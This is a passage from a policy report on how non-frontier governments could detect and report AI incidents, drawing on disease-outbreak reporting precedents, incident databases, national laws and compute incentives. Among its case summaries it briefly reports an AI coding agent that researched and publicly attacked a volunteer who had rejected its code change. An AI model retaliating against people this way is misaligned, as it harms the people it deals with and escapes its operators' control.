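A harder problem is that all 54 countries went through each change at the same time. Comparison with measles can reveal a general shift in health reporting, but not a change specific to meningitis. For example, the 1996 epidemic may have made health ministries take meningitis more seriously whether or not they were offered vaccine.

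The study also provides little evidence about how quickly governments reported. It counted a country that disclosed a January epidemic in December the same as one that warned WHO within a week. The results therefore suggest that governments became more willing to admit to cases, but they don't show whether governments reported earlier, which is what an AI arrangement would reward.

### What honest reporting has cost

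The Saudi rule was a fairly mild penalty, and other countries have lost far more by reporting outbreaks. Reporting cholera in 1991 cost Peru $790 million. Laxminarayan and Malani quote its health minister as saying that nothing compared to the loss of the markets other countries had taken away. Mexico reported swine flu promptly in 2009, and 20 countries banned its pork. Its exports of fresh pork to Japan fell by more than 60%, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (Lencucha and Bandara, 2021).

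South Africa's experience in 2021 is especially discouraging for a country considering investment in detection. Its scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the government reported it to WHO on 24 November. Within two days Britain had suspended flights from South Africa and five nearby countries, and the European Union and the United States soon restricted travel too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were in effect punishing it for its advanced genetic sequencing. Dutch authorities later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

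Governments were still responding to outbreaks with travel restrictions in 2026. By late May, 15 countries had restricted travel from the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda and South Sudan during that year's Ebola outbreak, even though South Sudan had not recorded a case (Cullinan's *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*, 2026). In June, WHO's director-general asked governments to reconsider their restrictions on Uganda because it was reporting openly (allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda*, 2026).

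Since the nineteenth century, international health law has rested on a bargain in which countries report outbreaks early and others, in return, avoid excessive limits on travel and trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (Bates, Moon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that governments have rarely, if ever, kept to this bargain. Lencucha and Bandara argue that, given this record, not reporting can be rational. They suggest a dedicated fund for countries that report and then suffer from restrictions, though they note that critics faulted an earlier World Bank facility for releasing money late and on overly strict terms. In 2026, Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* also proposed a new funding mechanism.

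A promise not to punish a country for reporting an outbreak offers weak protection when nearly 200 governments, and many tourists and importers, can still punish it. The meningitis scheme worked better because it gave countries something they could use. Promises might be somewhat more effective for AI, because a few companies and two governments control most access to advanced models and chips. If they committed in writing not to suspend service to a country for reporting an incident, that would remove part of the penalty, but investors could still leave.

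### Do governments fail to notice, or fail to tell?

Laxminarayan and colleagues conclude that, in the long term, incentives are likely to do more than surveillance aid to encourage prompt reporting. Their study cannot test this because it does not measure surveillance aid. Evidence on how outbreaks are discovered suggests a different obstacle to prompt reporting.

Some of the best evidence comes from work on the "7-1-7" target. A country meets it by detecting an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notifying a public health authority within 1 day of detection, and completing a set of early response steps, such as confirming the cause in a laboratory, within 7 days of notification. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 public health events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and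 Uganda.

| Step | Events that met the target | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect within 7 days | 22 of 41 (54%) | 6 days | 157 days |
| Notify within 1 day | 29 of 41 (71%) | 0 days | 24 days |
| Respond within 7 days | 20 of 41 (49%) | 8 days | 72 days |
| All three | 11 of 41 (27%) | | |

Countries missed the detection target more often than the notification target. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not know or suspect the disease, which accounted for 12 of the 41 obstacles officials named. Notification most often failed because whoever found the event did not tell the right authority. None of the study's categories covers fear of lost trade.

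That absence proves little about governments' motives. "Notify" here means telling a health authority inside the country, so a ministry could meet the target without telling WHO anything. Government officials also chose the events and identified the obstacles themselves, so an outbreak that a ministry had hidden would be unlikely to appear in the sample.

Larger datasets show mixed results. A WHO review of 296 outbreaks in Africa from 2017 to 2019 found a median of 8 days to detection and 3 days to notification, according to Research Outreach. In Thailand, however, notification was the weakest step. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in 2024 and 2025, of which 85% met the detection target and 73% the notification target. No event in a hotel met all three targets. 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak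 performance in five countries* (2026) attributes Thailand's delays to patients seeking care late, poor coordination between agencies and low awareness among clinicians, although hotels have a commercial reason to keep an outbreak quiet.

Familiarity with a hazard seems to help. In Zambia, 60% of cholera events met the full target, compared with 33% of events involving mpox and unfamiliar hazards, though the study included only 35 outbreaks. AI incidents are unfamiliar almost everywhere, so difficulty detecting them could limit reporting even more than it does for disease.

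A reward can bring in reports sooner if a government can already detect incidents. Many of the countries that stopped reporting meningitis after 1988 had reported it before, so they could presumably still find cases, and a reward was enough to bring reports back. No non-frontier government has a comparable routine for AI incidents. Offering Kenya a reward might achieve little until its officials can recognise an incident. The Netherlands, however, may already know of incidents it does not want to publicise. A reward can also encourage a government to build the capacity to detect incidents, as the reporting model implies, but that takes time.

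Some spending helps with both problems. Nigeria set up a flexible fund for investigating outbreaks, and the median time to respond fell from 6 days to 2, according to research that Bochner and colleagues cite. Officials have more reason to raise an alarm if money follows immediately.

### The pathogen-sharing bargain in December 2026

WHO's members are still trying to write a much broader exchange into law. The International Health Regulations require governments to notify WHO quickly of events that could become international emergencies. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 made fairness between countries a guiding principle and created a mechanism to coordinate funding, though not a new fund. They also set up an implementation committee, which has no power to punish.

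Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, point out that the amendments left out both the sharing of pathogen samples and clearer rules on travel restrictions that could delay reporting. Eleven countries, including the United States, initially rejected the amendments. Brazil and the Netherlands were among seven that said they first needed parliamentary approval.

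The reward is supposed to come from the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025. Countries would quickly share pathogens with pandemic potential and their genetic sequences, and would receive fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. But the details are left to an annex, which members must adopt before the agreement can open for signature.

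In May 2026, countries negotiating the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing plans. The Africa Group wants the countries that provide pathogens to keep control of samples and raw data, and it wants binding obligations on users from an early stage. The European Union prefers to link existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, and it warns that rigid contracts could slow research and lead companies to bypass the system. In September, negotiators still had not agreed on what a country must do after it detects a pathogen (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed that they now aim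 to finish by May 2027.

The United States left WHO in January 2026, so the annex may not bind one of the countries most able to supply benefits. There is no general system for exchanging samples for benefits, but there is a working one for influenza. WHO's members created it in 2011 after Indonesia withheld virus samples in a dispute over access to vaccines.

The annex is also only a loose precedent for AI, because it would reward countries for handing over samples and data, which a government could do long after it should have raised the alarm. The meningitis scheme is closer to what an AI arrangement needs, because countries received doses only if they showed that an epidemic was under way.

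### Where the comparison with pathogens breaks down

A government that holds the only samples of a new virus can bargain with them, because vaccine makers need the virus or its genetic sequence. An open-weight model gives a government no such leverage. If criminals in Nairobi used GLM-5.3, Kenya could not withhold the model, because anyone can download it.

However, a government may have the only evidence of what happened. Police may have seized a machine that holds the only copy of a fine-tuned model. A local company that hosts a model may have logs of what its users asked. Hospitals may have records of how attackers got in, along with victims' data that privacy law prevents them from sending abroad. Nigeria had access to defectors who could describe how Boko Haram trained its members.

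Such evidence gives a government little to bargain with when a company hosted the model, because the company has its own logs. It is most useful when someone ran a private copy, because outsiders would find those incidents hardest to investigate themselves.

Even that advantage may not last, because altered weights are a file, and a country that receives a copy can duplicate it without limit. Genetic sequences have the same problem, which helps explain why the Africa Group wants control over raw data as well as samples. Other countries also soon find their own samples of a spreading virus, as the Netherlands did with Omicron. A privately fine-tuned model may never turn up anywhere else, so the evidence could stay exclusive for longer, but that evidence becomes less useful if the attackers change their methods.

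Some of the proposed rules for samples would suit AI evidence. Under both plans for the annex, a laboratory would need a binding agreement on intended use, safety and any further transfers before passing on a sample. Each sample would have a permanent identifier linking it to the data derived from it. A government handing over a dangerous fine-tuned model would want similar terms. Tracing a model would be less reliable than tracing a sample, because a digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy of a file, but even slight training changes the fingerprint.

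No AI benefit fully matches vaccine doses as a reward for reporting. WHO can send doses only to countries that report, and the doses help with the problem they reported. A country without meningitis has little use for meningitis vaccine, which limits the temptation to invent an epidemic. A software fix helps everyone who installs it, including people in countries that reported nothing, and withholding it from them would be dangerous. Computing power can go to a single country, but it may do nothing to stop an attack, and every government wants more of it whether or not it has had an incident. A team of outside engineers comes closest, but nobody can stockpile engineers the way health agencies stockpile vaccine.

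Disease agencies sometimes lack a suitable reward too. The Bundibugyo type of Ebola caused the 2026 outbreak. Scientists had identified it nearly two decades earlier, but there was still no licensed vaccine or treatment for it. The African Union's health agency criticised this gap in allAfrica's *U.S. Travel Restrictions Related to the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak*.

The meningitis scheme also had a simple test for who qualified, because WHO could compare weekly cases with a threshold. AI incidents have no comparable threshold. For example, counting a hospital's encrypted computers does not show whether an AI model or the criminals themselves planned the attack.

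Countries that report AI incidents might also face milder penalties than Peru or South Africa did. A travel ban is aimed at people who might carry a disease out of the affected country, but if the model behind an incident is already available everywhere, cutting off the country that reported it would protect nobody. However, many of the bans on Mexican pork also had little to do with real risk, and nobody has yet observed how investors or AI companies treat a country that reports a serious incident.

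Finally, AI incidents often involve people who, unlike a virus, can react to a public report. A criminal group may wipe its machines or move to servers in another country, and others can learn the method from the report. A government might therefore need to warn other states in confidence first, which would delay the public warning that hospitals and companies need to protect themselves.

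## What a non-frontier government can detect

Much of the evidence a government needs to detect an AI incident is unavailable to it. How the user accessed the model determines what evidence exists and who has it.

### Who holds the evidence

When someone misuses a hosted model, the developer usually has the best evidence, including account details, payments and conversations. Anthropic, for example, discovered a state-sponsored group linked to China using its programming agent, Claude Code, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. The break-ins could have looked like ordinary hacking to the organisations under attack.

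*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) calls this problem detection asymmetry. For most kinds of incident, developers see nearly all the early signs but have the least reason to report them. A developer can't tell whether a dangerous conversation led to harm, while the hospital or police force dealing with the harm can't see the conversation. A foreign government can ask the developer for its records, but a formal request usually goes through the developer's home government and often takes months. By then the developer may have deleted the records.

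A government can order a local firm that runs an open-weight model to hand over its records, but the firm may not have kept any. Downloaded weights don't record anything by themselves. The firm has to set up software that stores what users asked and what the model answered, and it may have commercial or privacy reasons not to. Kenya's government could therefore have full legal power over a Kenyan bank and still find no record of what the bank's model did last month.

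When a model runs on rented foreign servers, the cloud company knows who paid, which machines the customer used, when they ran and roughly how much data moved, but it doesn't normally know what the model was doing. The customer's own files may show that, but they usually disappear soon after the customer shuts down the machines, so investigators have to ask for them quickly.

A fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model running on private hardware leaves no records with any company. The government sees only the harm unless police find the machine or, as with Boko Haram, someone involved agrees to talk.

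### Noticing harm, suspecting AI and identifying the model

A government has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part and work out which model was involved. It can fail at any of these steps, and different people are responsible for each.

Hospitals, banks and police forces notice most harm, as they did before AI existed. They are good at noticing sudden harm, such as a network failure, but much worse at noticing harm spread thinly over many people. If an AI system wrongly rejects one in 200 applications for a welfare payment, each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal.

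AI incidents probably go undetected mainly because nobody recognises AI's part in them. When an organisation's own AI system fails, staff may suspect it if they know the system is there. India's national cyber response team, CERT-In, advised organisations in May 2026 to keep an inventory of their AI systems, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). An inventory doesn't help when AI was the attacker's tool. Investigators then have to rely on clues such as unusual speed or fluent fraudulent messages in several languages, and skilled people can produce both without AI.

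It can be hard to establish whether AI contributed to an incident, or which model was involved. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examined, Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody confirmed that AI had played any part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. In another, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to a piece of software. The agent's involvement was obvious, but its operator and the model behind it remained unknown.

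The middle step, suspecting that AI was involved, can limit detection more than failing to notice incidents does. In an invented example, a country has 100 AI incidents in a year. Its authorities notice 60, suspect AI in one-fifth of those, and identify the model in half of the cases they suspect, so they recognise 12 AI incidents and identify the model in six. If better monitoring raised the number noticed to 90, they would recognise 18. If they still noticed 60 but suspected AI in half of them, they would recognise 30. Outbreak investigators have a similar problem, since the most common reason health workers detect a disease late is that they do not suspect it.

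A government does not need to identify the model involved before it reports an incident. Other states can still look for the same pattern of attack, and a developer that receives the report may be able to identify its own model from its logs.

### What the incident databases cover

Public databases contain few incidents from poorer countries. Between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of records in the AI Incident Database, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population, but people there probably use AI less than people in richer regions do, so its true share of incidents is unknown and might be well below a fifth.

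Both databases depend on what becomes public. The OECD built its monitor to scan news automatically. *The OECD AI Incidents Monitor*, an article introducing the first version, reported that it covered 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day, but described the incidents reported in the media as only a small part of the total. The AI Incident Database also searches regional sources, including African newspapers and fact-checking services. This may be one reason why Africa's share is three times as large in that database, although the two databases also differ in what they count.

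Most of the African incidents in the databases involve deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda suggests this is because such harms are easier to discover than harms that are diffuse or happen inside less visible institutions. For example, a fake video of a politician circulates in public, where fact-checkers look for it, while newspapers may never learn of a faulty AI system in a government office.

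The low percentages therefore can't show that Africa has few AI incidents, or how many are missing from the data. A country that starts looking harder for incidents will also appear to become more dangerous, because its count will rise even if nothing else changes.

### Why reporting criteria miss incidents

Better rules about what to report may not help a government that lacks data. Gomez and colleagues drew on AI law and on fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety to develop eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They applied the criteria to ten documented cases. The last column below is an inference about who would have the necessary information and is not part of their study.

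| Criterion | What it asks | Who is most likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| AI causation | Did AI contribute to the incident? | The developer, or investigators who have the user's machine |
| Scope | Does an exclusion apply, for example for military systems? | The government |
| Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? | The developer |
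| Pattern | Do earlier incidents share its cause? | Anyone who collects reports from many companies or countries |
| Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it? | Hospitals, police and affected businesses |
| Cross-border spread | Does containment require several countries to act? | Several governments together |
| Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? | Several governments, perhaps much later |
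| Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness elsewhere? | The developer, or the researcher who found it |

Each case was given one of three ratings. "Escalate" meant that countries needed to coordinate a response, "alert" that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" that no international response was necessary. Five of the ten cases were rated "escalate": the espionage campaign that Anthropic found, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and the planting of Russian disinformation in AI training data. Two were rated "alert": the coding agent, and an exposed database from which researchers obtained 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. The other three were rated "discard": the ricin plot, a military targeting system, and an alleged failure by OpenAI to tell authorities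 about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting.

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI clearly played a part, but less well for near misses and harm that built up gradually. Gomez and colleagues trace the difficulties to three layers, each dependent on the one before: data (who can detect what), definitions of incidents and harms, and the rules that trigger a report. A government with even the best reporting rule would still find little if nobody in the country could detect the events it covered.

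In this small desk exercise, the team tested its own criteria on ten cases it had selected, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The account of the two gradual harms is hard to follow, because the team reports that both passed the severity test once it combined many small incidents, but that neither reached the required level in any single category of harm. Nobody has tried the criteria in a ministry with incomplete evidence and a deadline. The study is still useful because it identifies four specific ways existing rules miss incidents, and each affects a state with little data differently.

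Many reporting rules apply only once harm is confirmed, but a developer may see a model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues propose listing a few such events that must be reported at once, as a single case of smallpox must be under WHO's rules. A poorer state would then not have to measure harm. But developers will usually see the listed events first, so the list would achieve little unless they passed on what they saw.

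Rules also tend to assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok users created about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, but any one image might have been rated only moderately severe. The EU's digital resilience law for finance (DORA) addresses this by requiring firms to combine incidents that share a cause. A state with few reports may still be unable to see a pattern. If five neighbouring countries each have two cases, someone has to combine all ten to see it.

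Some reporting thresholds are hard to test in practice. The EU AI Act counts certain breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but a developer can't easily recognise one from its data. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are clear but very high. For Kenya, $1 billion is close to 1% of annual economic output. DORA's thresholds are more practical and include more than 100,000 affected clients, an interruption of over 24 hours or a loss above €100,000. A small state could adopt similar thresholds with lower figures, because counting customers and hours doesn't require AI expertise.

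Finally, nearly all the rules cover discrete events, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A reporting rule would apply to this either permanently or never, depending on whether it counted as an incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. That requires a baseline, and private developers hold most of the relevant data. A poorer state could start with figures it already has, such as complaints about online scams, and investigate sudden increases without first knowing whether AI caused them.

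### What governments have set up so far

Most countries already have a national cyber response team that could receive AI incident reports. These teams take reports of computer attacks, help victims and warn others. *National CIRT*, an undated page from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, counts 143 of them. If each belongs to a different UN member state, about 50 of the 193 members have none. ITU has set up teams in 15 countries, including Kenya, Ghana and Zambia. The count doesn't show how capable each team is, and a team that can clean up an infected network may have nobody who can examine a fine-tuned model.

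India is a non-frontier state with a lot of capacity. CERT-In held 10 cybersecurity exercises in June and July 2026 for 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, and it sends automated, tailored alerts, according to ANI's *India Steps Up Cyber Defence Against AI-Enabled Threats* (2026). In July it also opened an "AI war room" to look for weaknesses in advanced foreign models, according to Raj's *CERT-In AI War Room* (2026).

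On 4 November 2026, CERT-In issued guidelines requiring government bodies and private companies to report all AI-related security incidents within six hours. Organisations should also keep logs for 180 days and be able to trace prompts and changes to their systems (Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026)). If firms comply, investigators will have records from locally run models that might not otherwise have been kept. But the guidelines give no legal basis, start date or consequences for ignoring them (Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026)).

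The guidelines deal with security incidents, so they might not cover an AI system that wrongly refuses people welfare payments. A national incident database could fill that gap. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) proposed a network of regional and sector databases that a central one could search, with an independent ombudsman in charge. It would collect cases automatically from news and court documents and accept reports from companies and citizens. The paper also proposed a separate public register of the AI systems that government uses. In January 2026, a white paper from India's Principal Scientific Adviser also proposed a national database, according to *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). The database appears to remain a proposal.

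Vietnam has gone further in law. Its AI Act, which took effect on 1 March 2026, defines a serious incident as one that causes significant harm or risks causing it, so near misses can count. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a government translation, shows that developers, providers, professional deployers and ordinary users must all notify authorities of serious incidents. The law counts anyone who fine-tunes a model and controls its parameters as a developer, so in principle a criminal who does this must report any serious incident the model causes, though few are likely to do so.

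A Vietnamese decree in force since 1 May requires providers and deployers to send a preliminary report within 72 hours for urgent incidents and within five working days for other serious ones. They must also preserve the logs and follow up within 15 days. Reports are supposed to go through a national online portal, but as of 5 June it had not opened and the government had announced no formal alternative (Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026)).

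South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places special safety duties on models that reach California's training threshold of 10^26 operations and meet other conditions. A draft notice from September 2025 would have required a report within seven days of a serious incident, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, though the final version may differ. Most models that people can run at home fall below the threshold. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year in which it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths (Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026)). Large foreign AI companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative there, which gives officials a local contact for hosted models.

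Brazil has no general AI law yet. Its main bill, as introduced in 2023, would require companies to report serious security incidents to a regulator. The Senate has approved the bill, but the lower house postponed its vote until after the 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still before the lower house, together with 37 related proposals (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026)).

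These national rules would mainly help governments learn about incidents from organisations willing to follow the law. They are very new, and there is no public evidence yet of how many reports they have produced.

### Ways to detect more

Governments have several ways to improve detection. Nobody has published comparable costs, so the table gives only rough judgements.

| Option | Likely cost | What it would mainly reveal | What it would mainly miss |
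|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting desk in the cyber response team | Low, if a team already exists | Attacks and failures that victims have noticed | Harm that nobody connects with AI |
| Duties on local deployers | Low for government, higher for firms | Failures and misuse of locally run models | Private copies and servers abroad |
| Alerts from foreign developers | Low for the receiving government | Misuse of hosted models, sometimes before harm occurs | Open-weight models run by others |
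| Regional forensic laboratory | High, but several countries can share it | Models on machines that police have seized | Cases with no machine to examine |
| Testing in local languages | Moderate for each language, and recurring | Weak safeguards, before people exploit them | Most actual incidents |

A reporting desk is the obvious place to start because it improves the middle step, recognising AI's part. The response team could add questions to its existing form about whether the organisation ran any AI systems, whether the attackers' speed or messages suggested automation, and whether anyone has preserved the evidence. A few trained staff could follow up the most worrying answers. The desk should also accept information from local researchers, journalists and civil society groups, whom Iradukunda considers among the best placed to notice harm.

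People may hesitate to contact a desk that could punish them. A draft Indian standard for the telecoms sector emphasises learning from incidents over penalising those who report them, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. Countries without a response team would have to build one first. In 2025, an ITU project gave training and cybersecurity tools to 32 of the least developed countries and six small island states. A similar programme could include AI incidents.

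Duties on local deployers would help most where banks, hospitals and ministries run their own copies of open models. Keeping logs may be the most valuable duty, since investigators can't recover conversations that nobody recorded. Storing logs costs money and creates a privacy risk, so a government might limit the duty to important systems and set a fixed deletion date. Vietnam's two-stage deadline seems sensible because a firm can give a brief warning before it understands what happened. India's six-hour rule would bring faster warnings but probably more false alarms.

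Alerts from foreign developers would cost governments very little and give them information they could not collect themselves. If Anthropic or OpenAI saw an account planning attacks in Kenya, it could tell the Kenyan response team directly. But a company may misjudge which conversations are dangerous, as OpenAI allegedly did before the school shooting. Users can also disguise their location, so the alert might go to the wrong country. And some governments would be tempted to use alerts against journalists or political opponents. A company would have good reason to withhold information from those governments unless an agreement limited what they could request and how they could use it.

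Once police have found a private copy of a model, a forensic laboratory would be the best source of evidence about it. Its staff would copy the disk and look for saved conversations, then try to match the model to a published one. A digital fingerprint would identify only an unaltered copy, but staff can also compare the model's weights with those of published models, because fine-tuning often changes them only slightly. They could then test whether the alteration had removed safeguards or added dangerous abilities.

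Large models need expensive hardware even for testing. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites a study that found only 33 countries host data centres capable of training or running AI. Several African countries could reasonably share one laboratory, but they would need to agree in advance on how to move evidence across borders and whose cases come first.

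Governments can test AI models in local languages to look for problems before an incident. Models tend to be less safe in languages with little digital text. Iradukunda notes that their unsafe responses include advice on making bombs and committing fraud, and that speakers elsewhere could exploit the same weakness. A model's poor grasp of a language can also cause accidents. At the February 2026 launch of a research network on AI safety in poorer countries, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation pointed out that the local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking can translate literally as "thrown away water", so an AI health tool might miss an emergency (Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026)).

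A good test in a local language takes more than translating an existing one. Dias describes how researchers adapted an English test for social bias to India. Before they could begin their experiments, they checked and rewrote the questions, had people confirm that these made sense locally, translated them into seven languages, had the machine translations checked and designed new ways to score the answers. Access to a closed model can by itself cost thousands of dollars. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and the language organisation Masakhane works on about 50, so governments would have to choose a few widely spoken ones. They would also have to repeat the tests when important new models appear.

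Dias also lists fear of diplomatic backlash as an obstacle to independent testing in poorer countries. A government that publishes failures in an American or Chinese model may worry about how the company or its home government will respond. Some governments may also prefer not to look for incidents, because finding one forces them to decide whether to report it.

The best order for adopting these options depends on the country. Kenya already has a response team, so it could start by adding a reporting desk and seeking alerts from developers, then share a laboratory with its neighbours. India can afford all five options and might gain most from turning its six-hour guideline into an enforceable rule. The Netherlands already receives some company reports under EU law and has little need for special language testing, so its largest gap is probably in detecting incidents that involve private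 copies of models. These priorities are inferences from what each country has now, and no one has measured how many more incidents each option would reveal.

### Incidents that would still go unseen

Even a country with all five would miss many incidents involving private models. If a criminal uses a fine-tuned copy to write convincing messages for a bank fraud, the bank sees a fraud much like any other. Unless police seize the computer or an accomplice talks, there may be no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

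Incidents can also remain hidden when most of the harm occurs abroad. Suppose someone in Brazil runs a private model on a machine there and uses it to break into hospitals in Portugal. No victims in Brazil would alert the government to the attack. Portuguese investigators would need another government's help to examine the machine, and they may not know which one to ask if the attacker works through servers in a third country.

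Secrecy would hide other cases. Vietnam's law does not apply to AI used solely for defence, security or secret communications, and governments elsewhere are unlikely to voluntarily disclose failures in such systems. Companies may quietly fix the fault behind a near miss that harmed no customer.

Some patterns are too widely scattered for any one observer to see. Intelligence analysis, investigative journalism and independent media audits exposed the Russian influence campaign in the Gomez study. AI developers would not have exposed it even if they had shared all their data with each other, because much of the evidence was outside their systems.

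## Offering compute and model access

Countries that struggle to detect AI incidents often also lack computing power and access to the strongest models. The United States and China control most of both, so these are natural incentives for them to offer governments that agree to report incidents. Some forms of compute and access suit a reporting bargain much better than others. Access can also end suddenly, as it did in June 2026, when customers around the world lost two leading models overnight.

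### What there is to offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three ways to spread AI's benefits internationally. Countries or companies can share the resources used to build AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; or the money AI earns, for example through cash transfers or a global development fund.

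A country can get computing power, or compute, in several ways. A frontier state can allow or subsidise exports of AI chips, which the recipient installs in its own data centre. It can also pay for cloud credits, which let the recipient use a company's machines up to a set value. Several countries can also share a cluster, a large group of connected machines, with each country getting a share of the time on it.

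Model access varies too. People in most countries can already pay for ordinary hosted models. A developer can also give chosen organisations a model before its public release, or a version with fewer safeguards that the public never gets. In a newer arrangement, defenders receive only a model's outputs, such as a suggested software fix, and cannot instruct the model themselves.

To work in a reporting bargain, an offer should be valuable to the recipient, arrive quickly and carry little risk of misuse. Suppliers should be able to withhold it from countries that do not take part and withdraw it from a government that hides incidents, although a recipient that knows the offer can be withdrawn may fear losing it for some other reason. The ratings below are judgements based on how each offer works, not on surveys or experiments.

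| Offer | Value to the recipient | Can suppliers exclude non-members? | Speed | Can suppliers withdraw it? | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, but only with electricity, buildings and staff | Yes, through export controls | Months or years | Hardly, after delivery | High, because the owner decides what runs on them |
| Cloud credits | High for poor countries, low for rich ones | Yes | Days | At once | Moderate |
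| Time on a shared cluster | Moderate | Yes | Days, once the cluster exists | Quickly | Fairly low if operators check users |
| Early or restricted model access | High for countries with skilled defenders | Yes, until other models catch up | Weeks or months, because of vetting | At once | High |
| Model outputs only | Moderate | Partly, since fixes spread | Days | At once | Low |
| Money | High for poor countries | Yes | Weeks or months | Only before payment | Diversion to other uses |

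Chips would give a country the most lasting capacity, but they are the hardest offer to use as a reward. According to an opinion column in Semafor, meeting Africa's growing demand for data centres would take up to $20 billion in investment, and Hardy Pemhiwa, head of the African data-centre company Cassava Technologies, sees financing as a bigger bottleneck than technology or demand. A free shipment of chips would therefore still leave Kenya to pay much of the cost of a data centre. If Kenya later hid an incident, the supplier could refuse new shipments and technical support but could not take back the chips.

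Cloud credits are easier to deliver and to stop. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, running 100 chips all year would cost about $1.75 million, which is a small sum for a donor but a large one for a Kenyan university. India would gain less from credits because, by late 2025, its government had assembled more than 38,000 AI chips for domestic users at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

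A government that joined a reporting arrangement would mainly gain permission to buy restricted models, since price is rarely the obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's strongest cybersecurity model. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. A security team that fed the model 10 billion tokens of code and logs and received 1 billion back would pay $120,000. Most governments could afford that, but Anthropic sells this model only to organisations it has vetted.

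### What benefit-sharing proposals say about conditions

Dennis and colleagues see conditional access as one way to get countries to cooperate on safety. Each country has a reason to ignore common standards, especially if it fears they will hold back its AI industry. Frontier states could counter this by offering benefits only to countries that join safety agreements and follow their rules. They compare this approach to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

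The report also warns that conditions can harm the recipient. A frontier state might break its promise after the recipient has built its plans around it, leaving the recipient worse off than before. Strict terms could also keep a country from developing its own technology, for instance by forbidding it to build competing models or requiring it to use only the supplier's cloud. As a precedent, Dennis and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol, under which many technology transfers came with intellectual property terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt what they received.

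*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also outlines what countries need in order to be ready to receive benefits. In a reporting arrangement, a readiness test could keep powerful models away from organisations that cannot secure them, but it could also exclude the countries with the least capacity, which are often the ones whose incidents would otherwise go unnoticed.

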